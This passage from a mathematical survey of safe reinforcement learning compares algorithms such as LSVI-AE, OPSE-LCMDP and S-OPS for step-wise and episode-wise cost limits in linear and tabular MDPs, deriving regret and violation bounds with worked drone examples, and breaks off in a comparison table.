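*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, a 2023 preprint published at AAAI in 2024, applies a penalty to violations of step-wise limits. Its algorithm, LSVI-AE (least-squares value iteration with aggressive exploration), requires every state to have a safe action but does not require that action to be known in advance.

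At each step it estimates the cost optimistically, as $\hat c = \langle\phi,\hat\gamma\rangle - \tilde\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, and takes the action that maximises

$$Q_h^k(s,a) - Z_h^k\,\big[\hat c_h^k(s,a) - \tau\big]_+ .$$

Only actions that look unsafe even under the optimistic estimate pay a penalty. Afterwards the penalty factor rises by the excess cost the learner has just incurred, and it never falls below a floor that grows with the episode number:

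$$Z_h^{k+1} = \max\Big\{Z_h^k + \big[c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k) - \tau\big]_+,\; k\Big\}.$$

Unlike $\lambda$ in the primal-dual methods, $Z$ never decreases, so cautious actions don't earn the right to be reckless later.

The paper calls this exploration aggressive because the learner tries doubtful actions early, when a pessimistic learner would avoid them. The earlier drone example shows why this can help. The drone can only hover or sprint, and an algorithm with a zero-violation guarantee could almost never sprint. LSVI-AE sprints at once. If sprinting costs 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, it keeps sprinting and loses nothing. If the cost is instead 0.6, the estimate is accurate, and the uncertainty after $n$ sprints is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, the drone stops after about 110 sprints, with a total excess of about 11. Whether that is acceptable depends on how an excess of 0.1 affects the drone.

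The violation bound has a short proof. The best safe action $a^*$ pays no penalty, because its optimistic cost is at most its true cost. If all estimated values lie between 0 and $H$, the learner would choose $a^*$ over any action with a penalty above $H$. The chosen action's optimistic cost therefore exceeds the limit by at most $H/Z_h^k$, which is at most $H/(k-1)$ from the second episode on. Its true cost exceeds the optimistic one by at most $2\tilde\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. Adding up over all steps and episodes gives

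$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H \big[c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k) - \tau\big]_+ \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H 2\tilde\beta\,\|\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\|_{(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}} + 2H^2\log K .$$

This is a hard violation in a particularly strict sense, since neither episodes nor single steps can cancel each other.

For linear costs, the paper states a violation bound of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{dK})$, which seems too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Its radius $\tilde\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the widths over episodes at each step by order $\sqrt{dK}$. Multiplying the two and summing over the $H$ steps gives a bound of order $Hd\sqrt K$.

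The bound for more general costs supports this correction. It assumes that the cost belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions whose smoothness depends on a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The violation is of order $H\gamma_K\sqrt K$, where the information gain $\gamma_K$ replaces the dimension $d$ and measures how much $K$ observations can reveal about the cost function. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_K$ is of order $d\log K$, so the formula again gives $Hd\sqrt K$ up to logarithms. $\gamma_K$ grows only polylogarithmically with $K$ for very smooth kernels, but for rough ones it can grow faster than $\sqrt K$, which makes the bound vacuous because it then grows faster than $K$.

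The stated regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ for both kinds of cost. Optimism is easy to prove, without blends or an enlarged bonus, because the action the learner picks always has at least as high an estimated value as $a^*$. However, LSVI-UCB's covering argument doesn't apply, so the regret bound needs a different one. LSVI-AE uses the same radius $\beta$ as LSVI-UCB, but it chooses actions greedily by a penalised value and then records their unpenalised value, which can jump when the choice of action changes. The same problem led Ghosh and colleagues to use a softmax. The violation bound doesn't depend on the covering argument, provided that the algorithm keeps its value estimates between 0 and $H$.

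The paper also proves lower bounds of order $Hd\sqrt{HK}$ for regret and $\sqrt{HK}$ for violation on hard instances. So a learner without prior safety knowledge can't improve on $\sqrt K$ in general.

### Efficient bounds on hard violation

Primal-dual methods had no sublinear bound on hard violation, even in tabular problems, until Müller and colleagues proved one of order $K^{0.93}$ in 2024. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the rate to $\sqrt{K}$. Both papers also bound "strong" regret, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best safe policy, so extra reward from unsafe episodes can't offset the shortfall in others. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), also for tabular problems, adds a safety margin that shrinks over time.

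For linear MDPs, *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (ICML 2026) introduced APMPO, an efficient algorithm. Its strong regret and hard violation are of order $\sqrt K$ under Slater's condition and $K^{3/4}$ without it.

Other recent work lets rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as if an adversary chose them. The proof behind OPDOP fails in this setting because it assumes that a learner can collect more reward than the benchmark only by breaking the safety limit. The benchmark is now the fixed safe policy that does best over the whole run, and it may do badly in any particular episode, so a learner can beat it while staying safe. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains this failure and replaces the argument with one that tracks how far the dual variable can drift. Its bounds on regret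 and cancelling violation are of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$.

*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) treats the same problem in linear MDPs but achieves only a $K^{3/4}$ rate. Yu and colleagues attribute this to uniform mixing, which OPDOP also uses. Mixing keeps the dual variable stable because it leaves every action with enough probability to become likely again quickly when the dual variable changes. But after many rounds of mixing, the policy is no longer a simple softmax, so the covering number grows.

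In October 2026 Yu and colleagues removed the mixing and reached $\sqrt K$, even if both rewards and costs change arbitrarily. Their price is an exponential function of an account $Z_k$ of past violations:

$$\lambda_k = \rho e^{\rho Z_k}, \qquad Z_{k+1} = Z_k + \hat V_c^k - b - R_k ,$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant. The deduction $R_k$ is larger when the current price is high compared with past prices. It offsets the part of the policy's regret that grows with the price, so the proof needs neither mixing nor a positive gap. The policy is a softmax of the sum of past estimates, divided by a number that grows with past prices. This keeps its parameters bounded, however high the price goes.

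The exponential could make the multiplier exponentially large in $K$, which is a problem because the covering number depends on the multiplier's logarithm. The algorithm therefore caps the multiplier at $K^8$, and the proof shows that, with high probability, it never reaches the cap.

To bound hard violation, Yu and colleagues replace $\hat V_c^k - b$ in the account with its positive part, so cautious episodes no longer earn credit. They also leave the cost out of the policy update after any episode whose estimated cost was below the limit. Both versions have regret and violation of order

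$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \sqrt{dH^5K} + d^3H^4 .$$

The table gives the rates for episode-wise limits in terms of $K$, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the gap.

| Work | Transitions | Regret and violation | Violation | Needs a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | mixture | $dH^3\sqrt K$ | cancelling | yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | linear | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | cancelling | yes |
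| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | linear | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | hard | no |
| *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm* | mixture | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | cancelling | yes |
| *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* | linear | order $K^{3/4}$ | cancelling | yes |
| APMPO | linear | order $\sqrt K$ | hard | yes |
| APMPO | linear | order $K^{3/4}$ | hard | no |
| Yu and colleagues | linear | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \sqrt{dH^5K}$ | either | no |

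The 2026 result largely removes the need for the $K^H$ search. Its total computing time grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states, but the learner has to see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, not just the values for the actions it took. Yu and colleagues say a few changes would let the algorithm handle noisy costs observed only for the actions taken, as long as the average costs stay fixed. They leave open how to learn efficiently from such limited feedback when rewards and costs change arbitrarily.

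The guarantee is also uninformative until the number of episodes is very large. With $d = 10$ and $H = 3$, the term $d^3H^4$ alone is 81,000, while no learner can violate the limit by more than 30,000 in 10,000 episodes. In a run of that length with two actions, the prescribed $\rho$ is so small that the penalty weight in the cancelling version stays below 0.001, and the drone would fly almost as if there were no limit.

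All of these algorithms are given the features in advance. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds hard violation when the learner has to find the features too. If total reward is at most 1 and the gap is $\xi$, its proof gives only the trivial bound for runs of fewer than about $\xi^{-4}$ episodes. This threshold is about 120 episodes for a gap of 0.3 and more than a million for a gap of 0.03.

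## How can every episode meet a limit on its expected total cost?

OPDOP and its successors start without a known safe policy, so they learn what is safe partly by running policies that exceed the limit. A learner that starts with a safe policy can avoid this. In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues published the first efficient algorithm for linear MDPs that, with high probability, keeps the expected total cost of every episode's policy at or below a limit $b$. It requires a known policy $\pi_0$ whose expected total cost is at most $b - \xi$, for some known gap $\xi > 0$. The formulas below again use costs in place of the paper's utilities, which leaves the gap unchanged.

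For the drone with a 2-unit battery, $\pi_0$ can be a short loop that uses 1.7 units on average, which gives $\xi = 0.3$. The loop only has to be safe from the state where every flight starts, whereas SLUCB-QVI requires a known safe action in every state. The learner can mix any two policies by picking one at random before takeoff, so the features don't have to be star-convex and the guarantee covers tabular problems.

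### Linear programs for small problems

The first algorithms with this guarantee were tabular, and they rely on occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that the learner is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The policy's expected total cost is

$$V_c^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a),$$

which is linear in $q$. The rules that make $q$ a valid occupancy measure are linear too. They say that the probability of being in a state at step $h+1$ equals the total probability of arriving there from step $h$. Finding the best policy under a cost limit is therefore a linear program, and standard solvers handle those well.

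*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact in its algorithm, OptPess-LP. An earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, avoided violations only when the transition probabilities were known, and had regret of order $T^{3/4}$. OptPess-LP estimates transitions, rewards and costs by counting and averaging. It raises each cost estimate enough to cover errors in both costs and transitions. It raises the reward estimates by more, adding $4H/\xi$ times the cost uncertainty to the ordinary bonus. Then it solves the linear program with these estimates.

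In the first episodes, the raised costs may be so high that no policy meets the limit. The learner therefore uses $\pi_0$ until the raised cost of $\pi_0$ falls below $b - \xi/2$, halfway between its true cost and the limit. For the drone, this threshold is 1.85 units. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the leading regret term is of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\xi$. For learners that know no safe policy, Liu and colleagues also bound the cancelling violation by a constant that doesn't depend on $K$.

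*DOPE* (2021) uses the known policy for a fixed number of episodes and then solves a similar problem, using pessimistic cost estimates and the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This improved the regret bound's dependence on the number of states. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) improved the dependence on episode length with DOPE+, whose leading regret term is of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^5K}/\xi$. This is smaller than OptPess-LP's leading term by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$, or about 22 for 100 states and 5 steps per episode.

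The linear program has on the order of $SAH$ variables, which is 2,000 for 100 states, 4 actions and 5 steps. A drone with ten sensors that each give one of ten readings has ten billion states, and no solver can handle a linear program that large.

### Why linear MDPs need another method

SLUCB-QVI splits feature vectors along the safe action's vector, whose cost is known. For a policy, the counterpart to this vector is the average feature vector at each step, and the policy's expected total cost is linear in these averages. But the averages depend on which states the policy reaches, which depends on the unknown transitions. So even though the learner knows what $\pi_0$ does in each state, it doesn't know the vectors it would have to split along.

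The usual tools for solving constrained problems also fail here. In the tabular setting, the estimated transitions are real probability distributions, so estimated values are linear in an occupancy measure. In a linear MDP, the regression predicts next-state values directly. The weights it implicitly gives to the next states may be negative and need not sum to one, so a prediction can be negative even if every next state has a positive value. The algorithm therefore has to clip each prediction to the range of possible values. Otherwise, the largest possible estimate could grow at every step of the backward pass, and the error bounds would grow with it.

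Clipping breaks the linearity, so the estimated cost of a blend of policies may differ from the blend of their estimated costs. Suppose the cost still to come can't exceed 3, and two ways of continuing a flight have unclipped estimates of 5 and 1. Clipping changes these to 3 and 1, which average 2. But if the drone chooses between them by a fair coin toss at the next step, the unclipped estimate is 3, which clipping doesn't change. Linear programs and the standard theory of Lagrange multipliers both require the blend's estimate to equal the average of the separate estimates.

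### OPLB-SP: using the safe policy only while it is uncertain

Kitamura and colleagues first solve the problem for episodes of one step. Their bandit algorithm, OPLB-SP, has to keep the expected cost of a randomised choice below $b$. Unlike OPLB, it never uses the feature vector of a safe action. It measures the uncertainty of a policy by its average width,

$$w_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\|a\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}},$$

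so that with high probability the estimated reward $\hat r_\pi$ and cost $\hat c_\pi$ are both within $\beta w_k(\pi)$ of the truth. In each round the learner does one of two things:

- If $\beta w_k(\pi_0) > \xi/2$, it uses $\pi_0$.
- Otherwise, it uses the policy that maximises $\hat r_\pi + \kappa\beta w_k(\pi)$ among those with $\hat c_\pi + \beta w_k(\pi) \le b$.

In the second case $\pi_0$ always passes the test, because its pessimistic cost is at most $b - \xi + 2\beta w_k(\pi_0) \le b$. Every policy that passes is safe as long as the error bounds hold.

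The first case can't happen often. Each time it does, the learner collects data with a policy whose average width is above $\xi/(2\beta)$. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of squared widths over the whole run to order $d\log K$, so the number of such rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d\beta^2}{\xi^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

More data never increases a width, so these rounds all come at the start. Unlike *DOPE*, the learner doesn't have to fix the length of this initial phase in advance. Suppose $\pi_0$ always picks the same action, whose feature vector has norm 1, and take $d = 2$, $\xi = 0.3$, noise of scale 0.1, $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Then $\beta$ is about 1.55, and the learner uses $\pi_0$ for 106 rounds before it starts to explore.

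The remaining problem is that the best safe policy $\pi^*$ may fail the pessimistic test. As in the proof for OPLB, a blend with the safe choice passes instead. Here, though, the safe policy has some uncertainty of its own. Write $w_0$ and $w_*$ for the average widths of $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$. If the learner follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\eta$ and $\pi_0$ otherwise, the pessimistic cost is at most

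$$(1-\eta)(b - \xi + 2\beta w_0) + \eta\,(b + 2\beta w_*),$$

and this is at most $b$ for

$$\eta = \frac{\xi - 2\beta w_0}{\xi - 2\beta w_0 + 2\beta w_*}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the blend earns at most $1-\eta$ less than $\pi^*$. The enlarged bonus has a surplus of $(\kappa-1)\beta\big((1-\eta)w_0 + \eta w_*\big)$. With this $\eta$, both widths cancel and the surplus equals $(\kappa-1)(1-\eta)\,\xi/2$. Setting $\kappa = 1 + 2/\xi$ makes it exactly $1-\eta$, the bound on the loss. When the safe policy is more uncertain, the blend can include less of $\pi^*$, but its bonus is also larger, and the two effects balance.

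For example, let $\xi = 0.3$, $\beta w_0 = 0.05$ and $\beta w_* = 0.4$. Then $\eta = 0.2$, so the blend may lose up to 0.8. The spare bonus is $\tfrac{2}{0.3}(0.8\times0.05 + 0.2\times0.4) = 0.8$. The blend has to exist, but the learner never has to compute it, because the policy the learner chooses looks at least as good.

The resulting regret is of order $d\beta^2/\xi^2 + \beta\sqrt{dK}/\xi$ up to logarithms. With noise of scale 1, $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$, which gives $d^2/\xi^2 + d\sqrt K/\xi$. (The paper simplifies the second term to $\sqrt{d^3K}/\xi$, which is larger than its theorem implies by a factor of $\sqrt d$.) The second term has the same order as the bound for OPLB, so replacing the safe action with a safe policy adds only the first term, which doesn't grow with $\sqrt K$.

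### Three value estimates

The algorithm for longer episodes is OPSE-LCMDP (optimistic-pessimistic softmax exploration for linear constrained MDPs). Kitamura and colleagues assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward and cost functions, so all its uncertainty is about transitions. Write $\hat P_hV$ for the regression's prediction of the next-state value $V$, and $w_h(s,a) = \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ for the width. For any policy, a backward pass computes three action-value functions:

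$$\begin{aligned}
\hat Q_{r,h} &= r_h + \text{clip}\big(\hat P_h\hat V_{r,h+1} + \beta w_h\big),\\
\hat Q_{c,h} &= c_h + \text{clip}\big(\hat P_h\hat V_{c,h+1} + \beta w_h\big),\\
\hat Q_{e,h} &= B w_h + \text{clip}\big(\hat P_h\hat V_{e,h+1} + \beta_e w_h\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two have the same form because optimism about rewards and pessimism about costs both mean estimating high. The radius $\beta$ is of order $dH$, as in LSVI-UCB.

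The third function treats uncertainty itself as a reward. Under an episode-wise limit, errors about cost build up over the whole flight. The extra bonus that makes up for pessimism therefore has to cover the expected total of the widths along the flight,

$$W_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H w_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The learner can't compute a policy's expected total cost exactly because it doesn't know which states the policy will reach. It estimates the total by regression, like any other value, and adds a bonus for the error in that estimate too. The multiplier $B$ is of order $dH^2/\xi$, and the radius $\beta_e$ is of order $dHB$.

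Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated cost of each policy that the algorithm considers satisfies

$$V_c^\pi \;\le\; \hat V_c^\pi \;\le\; V_c^\pi + 2\beta W_k(\pi).$$

The left inequality gives safety, and the right one limits how pessimistic the learner can be. This safety proof needs a covering argument, unlike the one for SLUCB-QVI, because expected total costs are value functions. OPSE-LCMDP avoids the difficulty that Roknilamouki and colleagues found because it tests the cost of a whole policy from the starting state and never removes individual actions, so it takes no maximum over a changing set of actions. It also uses a softmax, as Ghosh and colleagues did in 2022, to keep the separate reward and cost values from changing abruptly.

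### Searching for the right price

OPSE-LCMDP combines the three estimates with a price $\lambda$ on cost:

$$\pi_h^\lambda(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\alpha\big(\hat Q_{e,h}(s,a) + \hat Q_{r,h}(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat Q_{c,h}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

Each estimate at step $h$ depends only on the policy at later steps, so the algorithm can compute the policy and the estimates together, working backwards from the last step. The value $\hat V_r$ also includes a small reward for randomness, equal to $1/\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and $\log A$ for a uniform one. With this term, the softmax is the policy that maximises the combined value at each step.

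Before each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It computes $\pi^\lambda$ for a very high price $\lambda_{\max}$, of order $dH^4/\xi^2$. If even this policy has an estimated cost above $b$, the learner uses $\pi_0$ for the episode.
2. Otherwise it computes $\pi^\lambda$ for $\lambda = 0$. If that policy has an estimated cost of at most $b$, the learner uses it.
3. If neither applies, the algorithm bisects. It computes the policy for the midpoint of the interval from 0 to $\lambda_{\max}$ and keeps the lower half of the interval if this policy meets the limit, or the upper half if it doesn't. After a number of rounds of order $H$, up to logarithms, the learner uses the policy at the upper end.

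The policy at the upper end always meets the limit, since the algorithm only moves that end to prices that pass the test.

The earlier drone again chooses between climbing (reward 1, cost 0.8) and gliding (reward 0.2, cost 0.2) under a cost limit of 0.5. Part of the cost now comes after the choice, and the learner currently overestimates both total costs by 0.1. Climbing with probability $p$ then has an estimated cost of $0.3 + 0.6p$, which meets the limit for $p \le \tfrac13$. With $\alpha = 100$ and equal bonuses for both actions, the softmax policy climbs half the time at $\lambda = 1.333$ and a third of the time at $\lambda = 1.345$. Starting from an interval of length 100, bisection narrows $\lambda$ down to within 0.001 in 17 rounds. The drone then climbs on slightly less than a third of its flights, with a true expected cost of about 0.4, whereas the primal-dual drone kept jumping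 from one side of the limit to the other.

### Does a higher price make the policy safer?

With exact values, a higher price never makes the policy more costly. Let $F(\pi)$ be a policy's reward, including bonuses and entropy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies for prices $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

$$\begin{aligned}
F(\pi_1) - \lambda_1V_c^{\pi_1} &\ge F(\pi_2) - \lambda_1V_c^{\pi_2},\\
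F(\pi_2) - \lambda_2V_c^{\pi_2} &\ge F(\pi_1) - \lambda_2V_c^{\pi_1}.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(V_c^{\pi_1} - V_c^{\pi_2}) \ge 0$, so the expected total cost of $\pi_2$ is no higher than that of $\pi_1$. Kitamura and colleagues reach the same conclusion by using the fact that the best achievable value is convex in $\lambda$.

The estimated cost of the whole policy can rise with the penalty on cost at some penalty levels. A higher penalty might lower the estimated cost of some later state, and if the regression gives that state a negative weight, the estimated cost of an earlier action goes up.

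The proof handles this by treating the estimation errors as changes to the problem. When the error bounds hold, each estimate equals the exact value, under the true transitions, in a problem with slightly different rewards and costs. Each action's cost in this altered problem exceeds its true cost by between 0 and $2\beta w_h(s,a)$. The softmax policy for a given $\lambda$ is exactly optimal in the altered problem for that $\lambda$. But the altered problem changes with $\lambda$, so the two inequalities above no longer refer to the same values and can't be added.

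What the algorithm needs is weaker than monotonicity. It needs to know that a high enough price always works once $\pi_0$ is well understood, and comparing the softmax policy with $\pi_0$ at a single price is enough to show it. Suppose $W_k(\pi_0) \le \xi/(4\beta)$. Then $\pi_0$ costs at most $b - \xi/2$ in the altered problem. Let $F_{\max}$ be the most that any policy can earn there in rewards, bonuses and entropy. The softmax policy does at least as well as $\pi_0$ at price $\lambda$, and therefore

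$$\hat V_c^{\pi^\lambda} \;\le\; b - \frac{\xi}{2} + \frac{F_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

which is at most $b$ once $\lambda \ge 2F_{\max}/\xi$. Since $F_{\max}$ is about $H(B+1)$, a price of about $2H(B+1)/\xi$ is high enough. Kitamura and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to about $8H^2(B+1)/\xi$, which is more than this argument requires.

Bisection works even if the estimated cost doesn't always fall as the dual variable rises. The estimated cost is above $b$ at the lower end of the interval and at most $b$ at the upper end, and each round preserves this. The softmax makes the estimated cost a continuous function of the dual variable, so it crosses $b$ within the interval. The algorithm may not find the smallest dual variable that meets the limit, but it finds one at which the estimated cost is just below the limit, and the regret proof relies only on this property.

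The estimated cost can change by up to order $(KH)^H$ times the change in $\lambda$. Bisection halves the interval for $\lambda$ each round, so the number of extra rounds grows only with the logarithm of this factor. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $H = 3$, the factor adds about 45 rounds, whereas the 2024 search by Ghosh and colleagues needed on the order of $10^{12}$ candidates.

### How often does the learner fall back on the safe policy?

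The learner falls back on $\pi_0$ only if $\lambda_{\max}$ fails, which, by the argument above, can happen only while $W_k(\pi_0) > \xi/(4\beta)$. Each such episode collects data along $\pi_0$ where the widths are still large, so the elliptical potential lemma limits the number of these episodes, as in the bandit. The limit here is of order $d^3H^4/\xi^2$ times a logarithm.

Kitamura and colleagues state this as a bound on *all* episodes with $W_k(\pi_0) > \xi/(4\beta)$ and describe the proof as an extension of the one for bandits, but the extension isn't automatic. OPLB-SP uses $\pi_0$ in every round where it is uncertain, so each of those rounds provides data about $\pi_0$. In OPSE-LCMDP, the policy at $\lambda_{\max}$ may pass the test while $\pi_0$ is still uncertain. The algorithm then runs that policy instead, which may provide no data about $\pi_0$. The bandit argument therefore limits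 the number of fallbacks but not the number of uncertain episodes, which the regret proof needs to bound.

The learner could avoid the difficulty by explicitly checking an upper estimate of $W_k(\pi_0)$, which it can already compute with the third value function, and using $\pi_0$ whenever that estimate is too large. The estimate may be too high by a factor of order $dH$, so the number of fallbacks would grow to order $d^5H^6/\xi^2$, still logarithmic in $K$. The safety guarantee holds with or without this check, because the learner uses only $\pi_0$ or policies whose estimated cost is at most $b$.

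### The regret bound and the running time

Optimism again comes from a blend of $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$, this time of whole policies. Tossing a coin before the episode averages their occupancy measures, and some ordinary policy has exactly this average as its occupancy measure. While $W_k(\pi_0) \le \xi/(4\beta)$, the blend meets the pessimistic limit if it follows $\pi^*$ with probability

$$\eta = \frac{\xi}{\xi + 4\beta W_k(\pi^*)}.$$

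It loses at most $(1-\eta)H$ in reward, and the extra bonus is at least $\eta B\,W_k(\pi^*)$. The bonus is large enough to offset the loss if $B \ge 4\beta H/\xi$. This threshold is $4H/\xi$ times the radius for costs, $\beta$, and OptPess-LP uses the same multiplier in the tabular setting.

The softmax policy is optimal in its altered problem, so with multiplier $\lambda$ it does at least as well there as the blend. Its estimated reward, including the extra bonus, is therefore at least $V_r^* - \lambda(b - \hat V_c)$. Bisection makes the last term negligible, and if no search was needed, $\lambda$ is zero. The rest of the proof follows that of LSVI-UCB. The estimate exceeds the policy's true reward by at most a multiple of the episode's total width, and these totals sum to order $H\sqrt{dK}$ over all episodes.

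The theorem states that, with high probability, the learner meets the limit in every episode and has regret

$$R_K = \tilde O\Big(\underbrace{H^2\sqrt{d^3K}}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{H^4\sqrt{d^5K}}{\xi}}_{\text{pessimism}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}}_{\text{safe policy}}\Big).$$

The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB without a cost limit. The third comes from the episodes in which the learner is uncertain about $\pi_0$. It equals the bound on the number of these episodes, but each can lose up to $H$ in reward, so the term should be larger by a factor of $H$.

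The second term dominates in long runs, exceeding the first by a factor of $dH^2/\xi$, which is 300 for $d = 10$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 0.3$. A factor of $dH$ in this term arises because the learner is uncertain about its own future uncertainty. If it knew $W_k(\pi)$ for every policy, it would not need the bonus $\beta_ew_h$, and the term would be only $H^3\sqrt{d^3K}/\xi$.

In a tabular problem, the linear programming methods have much better regret bounds than OPSE-LCMDP. One-hot features give $d = SA$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the dominant term in the bound for OPSE-LCMDP is about 180,000 times as large as that for DOPE+. But if $d$ is fixed, neither the regret bound nor the running time of OPSE-LCMDP depends on the number of states. Each backward pass evaluates the estimates only at next states the learner has already visited, and each episode needs on the order of $H$ passes,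 up to logarithmic factors. The total running time is polynomial in $d$, $H$, $K$ and the number of actions.

### One limit and one starting state

OPSE-LCMDP handles a single limit. Limiting both a drone's energy use and its noise requires two penalty weights, and bisection has no obvious extension to two weights because raising the penalty on energy use may make the drone louder. Kitamura and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for several limits as an open problem.

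Tabular methods can already handle several limits at once. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse one called S-OPS, which also lets rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. S-OPS first picks a promising policy under optimistic cost estimates, so the policy may be unsafe. It then computes an upper bound $v$ on the policy's expected cost. If $v$ is above the limit, the learner tosses a coin before the episode and uses $\pi_0$ with probability

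$$p = \frac{v - b}{v - b_0},$$

where $b_0$ is a known upper bound on the cost of $\pi_0$. With several limits, it computes $p$ for each limit that $v$ exceeds and uses the largest.

For the drone with $b = 2$ and $b_0 = 1.7$, a new policy with $v = 2.6$ gives $p = \tfrac23$. The average is $\tfrac23\times1.7 + \tfrac13\times2.6 = 2$ units, which just meets the limit. The drone can therefore try the new policy on one flight in three before anyone knows whether it is safe. The limit holds only on average over the coin toss, so a flight with the new policy may consume up to 2.6 units in expectation.

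Zuo and Stradi also give an algorithm, MA-OPS, that replaces a poor starting policy. It uses the same coin toss to search for a policy with a larger safety gap. If $\rho$ is the largest gap of any policy, MA-OPS takes on the order of $1/(\xi\rho)$ episodes to find one with a gap of at least $\rho/2$, without breaking the limit during the search. It then uses this policy in place of $\pi_0$, and its total regret is of order $\sqrt K/\rho + 1/(\xi\rho)$, leaving out factors that depend on the size of the problem. If the known loop has a gap of 0.03 but another route has a gap of 0.3, the leading term is a tenth of $\sqrt K/\xi$. S-OPS and MA-OPS both keep separate estimates for every state and action, so they don't extend directly to large state spaces.

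The second restriction of OPSE-LCMDP is that every episode starts in the same state. We can still handle a random starting state with a fixed distribution by adding an artificial first step that leads to it. The limit then applies to the average over starting states. The proof fails if an adversary picks the starting state, because the count of fallbacks measures uncertainty along $\pi_0$ from one fixed state. Data from flights that start in calm weather may do little to reduce uncertainty about flights that start in a storm.

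The number of actions also has to be finite. The entropy term can add up to $H\log A/\alpha$ to an episode's estimated value, and this bound would be infinite for a continuous throttle. An operator could allow only a finite set of throttle settings, but the best available policy would then be slightly worse.

The assumption that the learner knows rewards and costs matters least. Kitamura and colleagues call the extension to unknown ones straightforward, and the error bounds support this, because estimating immediate costs from noisy measurements needs a radius of order $\sqrt d$, which is smaller than the radius of order $dH$ that the algorithm already allows for errors in the predicted next-state values. The learner also doesn't need to know the gap $\xi$ exactly, since it can estimate it by using $\pi_0$ for a while.

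As of late 2026, no published algorithm for linear MDPs seems to have removed the restriction to one limit or to one starting state. When Yu and colleagues reviewed the literature that October, they cited only the 2025 paper by Kitamura and colleagues for zero episode-wise violation in linear MDPs.

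## How much regret does safety cost?

A learner that must never break a limit has to stay further below it than necessary until it knows the costs, so it earns less reward. We can see how much less by putting the published regret bounds in common units and comparing them with lower bounds, which give the regret that no algorithm can avoid.

### The bounds in common units

Some papers count steps and others count episodes. Replacing $T$ with $KH$ turns $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ into $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$, the regret of LSVI-UCB without a limit. The published bound for SLUCB-QVI looks almost the same, but it also contains $\kappa$, which Amani and colleagues describe as a constant. Written out, it is

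$$\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T} = \Big(1 + \frac{2H}{\Delta}\Big)\,d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K ,$$

which is of order $d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt K/\Delta$ for a small gap. The comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* leaves out $\kappa$, so SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-AE appear to have equal regret. Kitamura and colleagues make the opposite kind of simplification. They list the corrected 2025 theorem for step-wise limits as $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}/\xi$, but for a small gap the theorem's bound is smaller than that by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

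The two safety gaps also have different units. $\Delta$ is measured in the cost of one step and is at most 1, while $\xi$ is measured in the total cost of an episode and can be as large as $H$. A drone that stays 0.3 below the limit at each of three steps has $\Delta = 0.3$ but $\xi = 0.9$. Zuo and Stradi suggest dividing episode costs by the episode length before comparing them with bandit costs. Otherwise a bound with $1/\xi^2$ can look better than one with $1/\xi$ only because $\xi$ is above 1.

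The table leaves out logarithms and terms that don't grow with $\sqrt K$, except that it includes the exploration phase of NCS-LSVI. The regret proofs for the three entries marked "as published" have gaps, and the violation bound for LSVI-AE also seems too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | What the learner needs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | no limit | nothing | polynomial |
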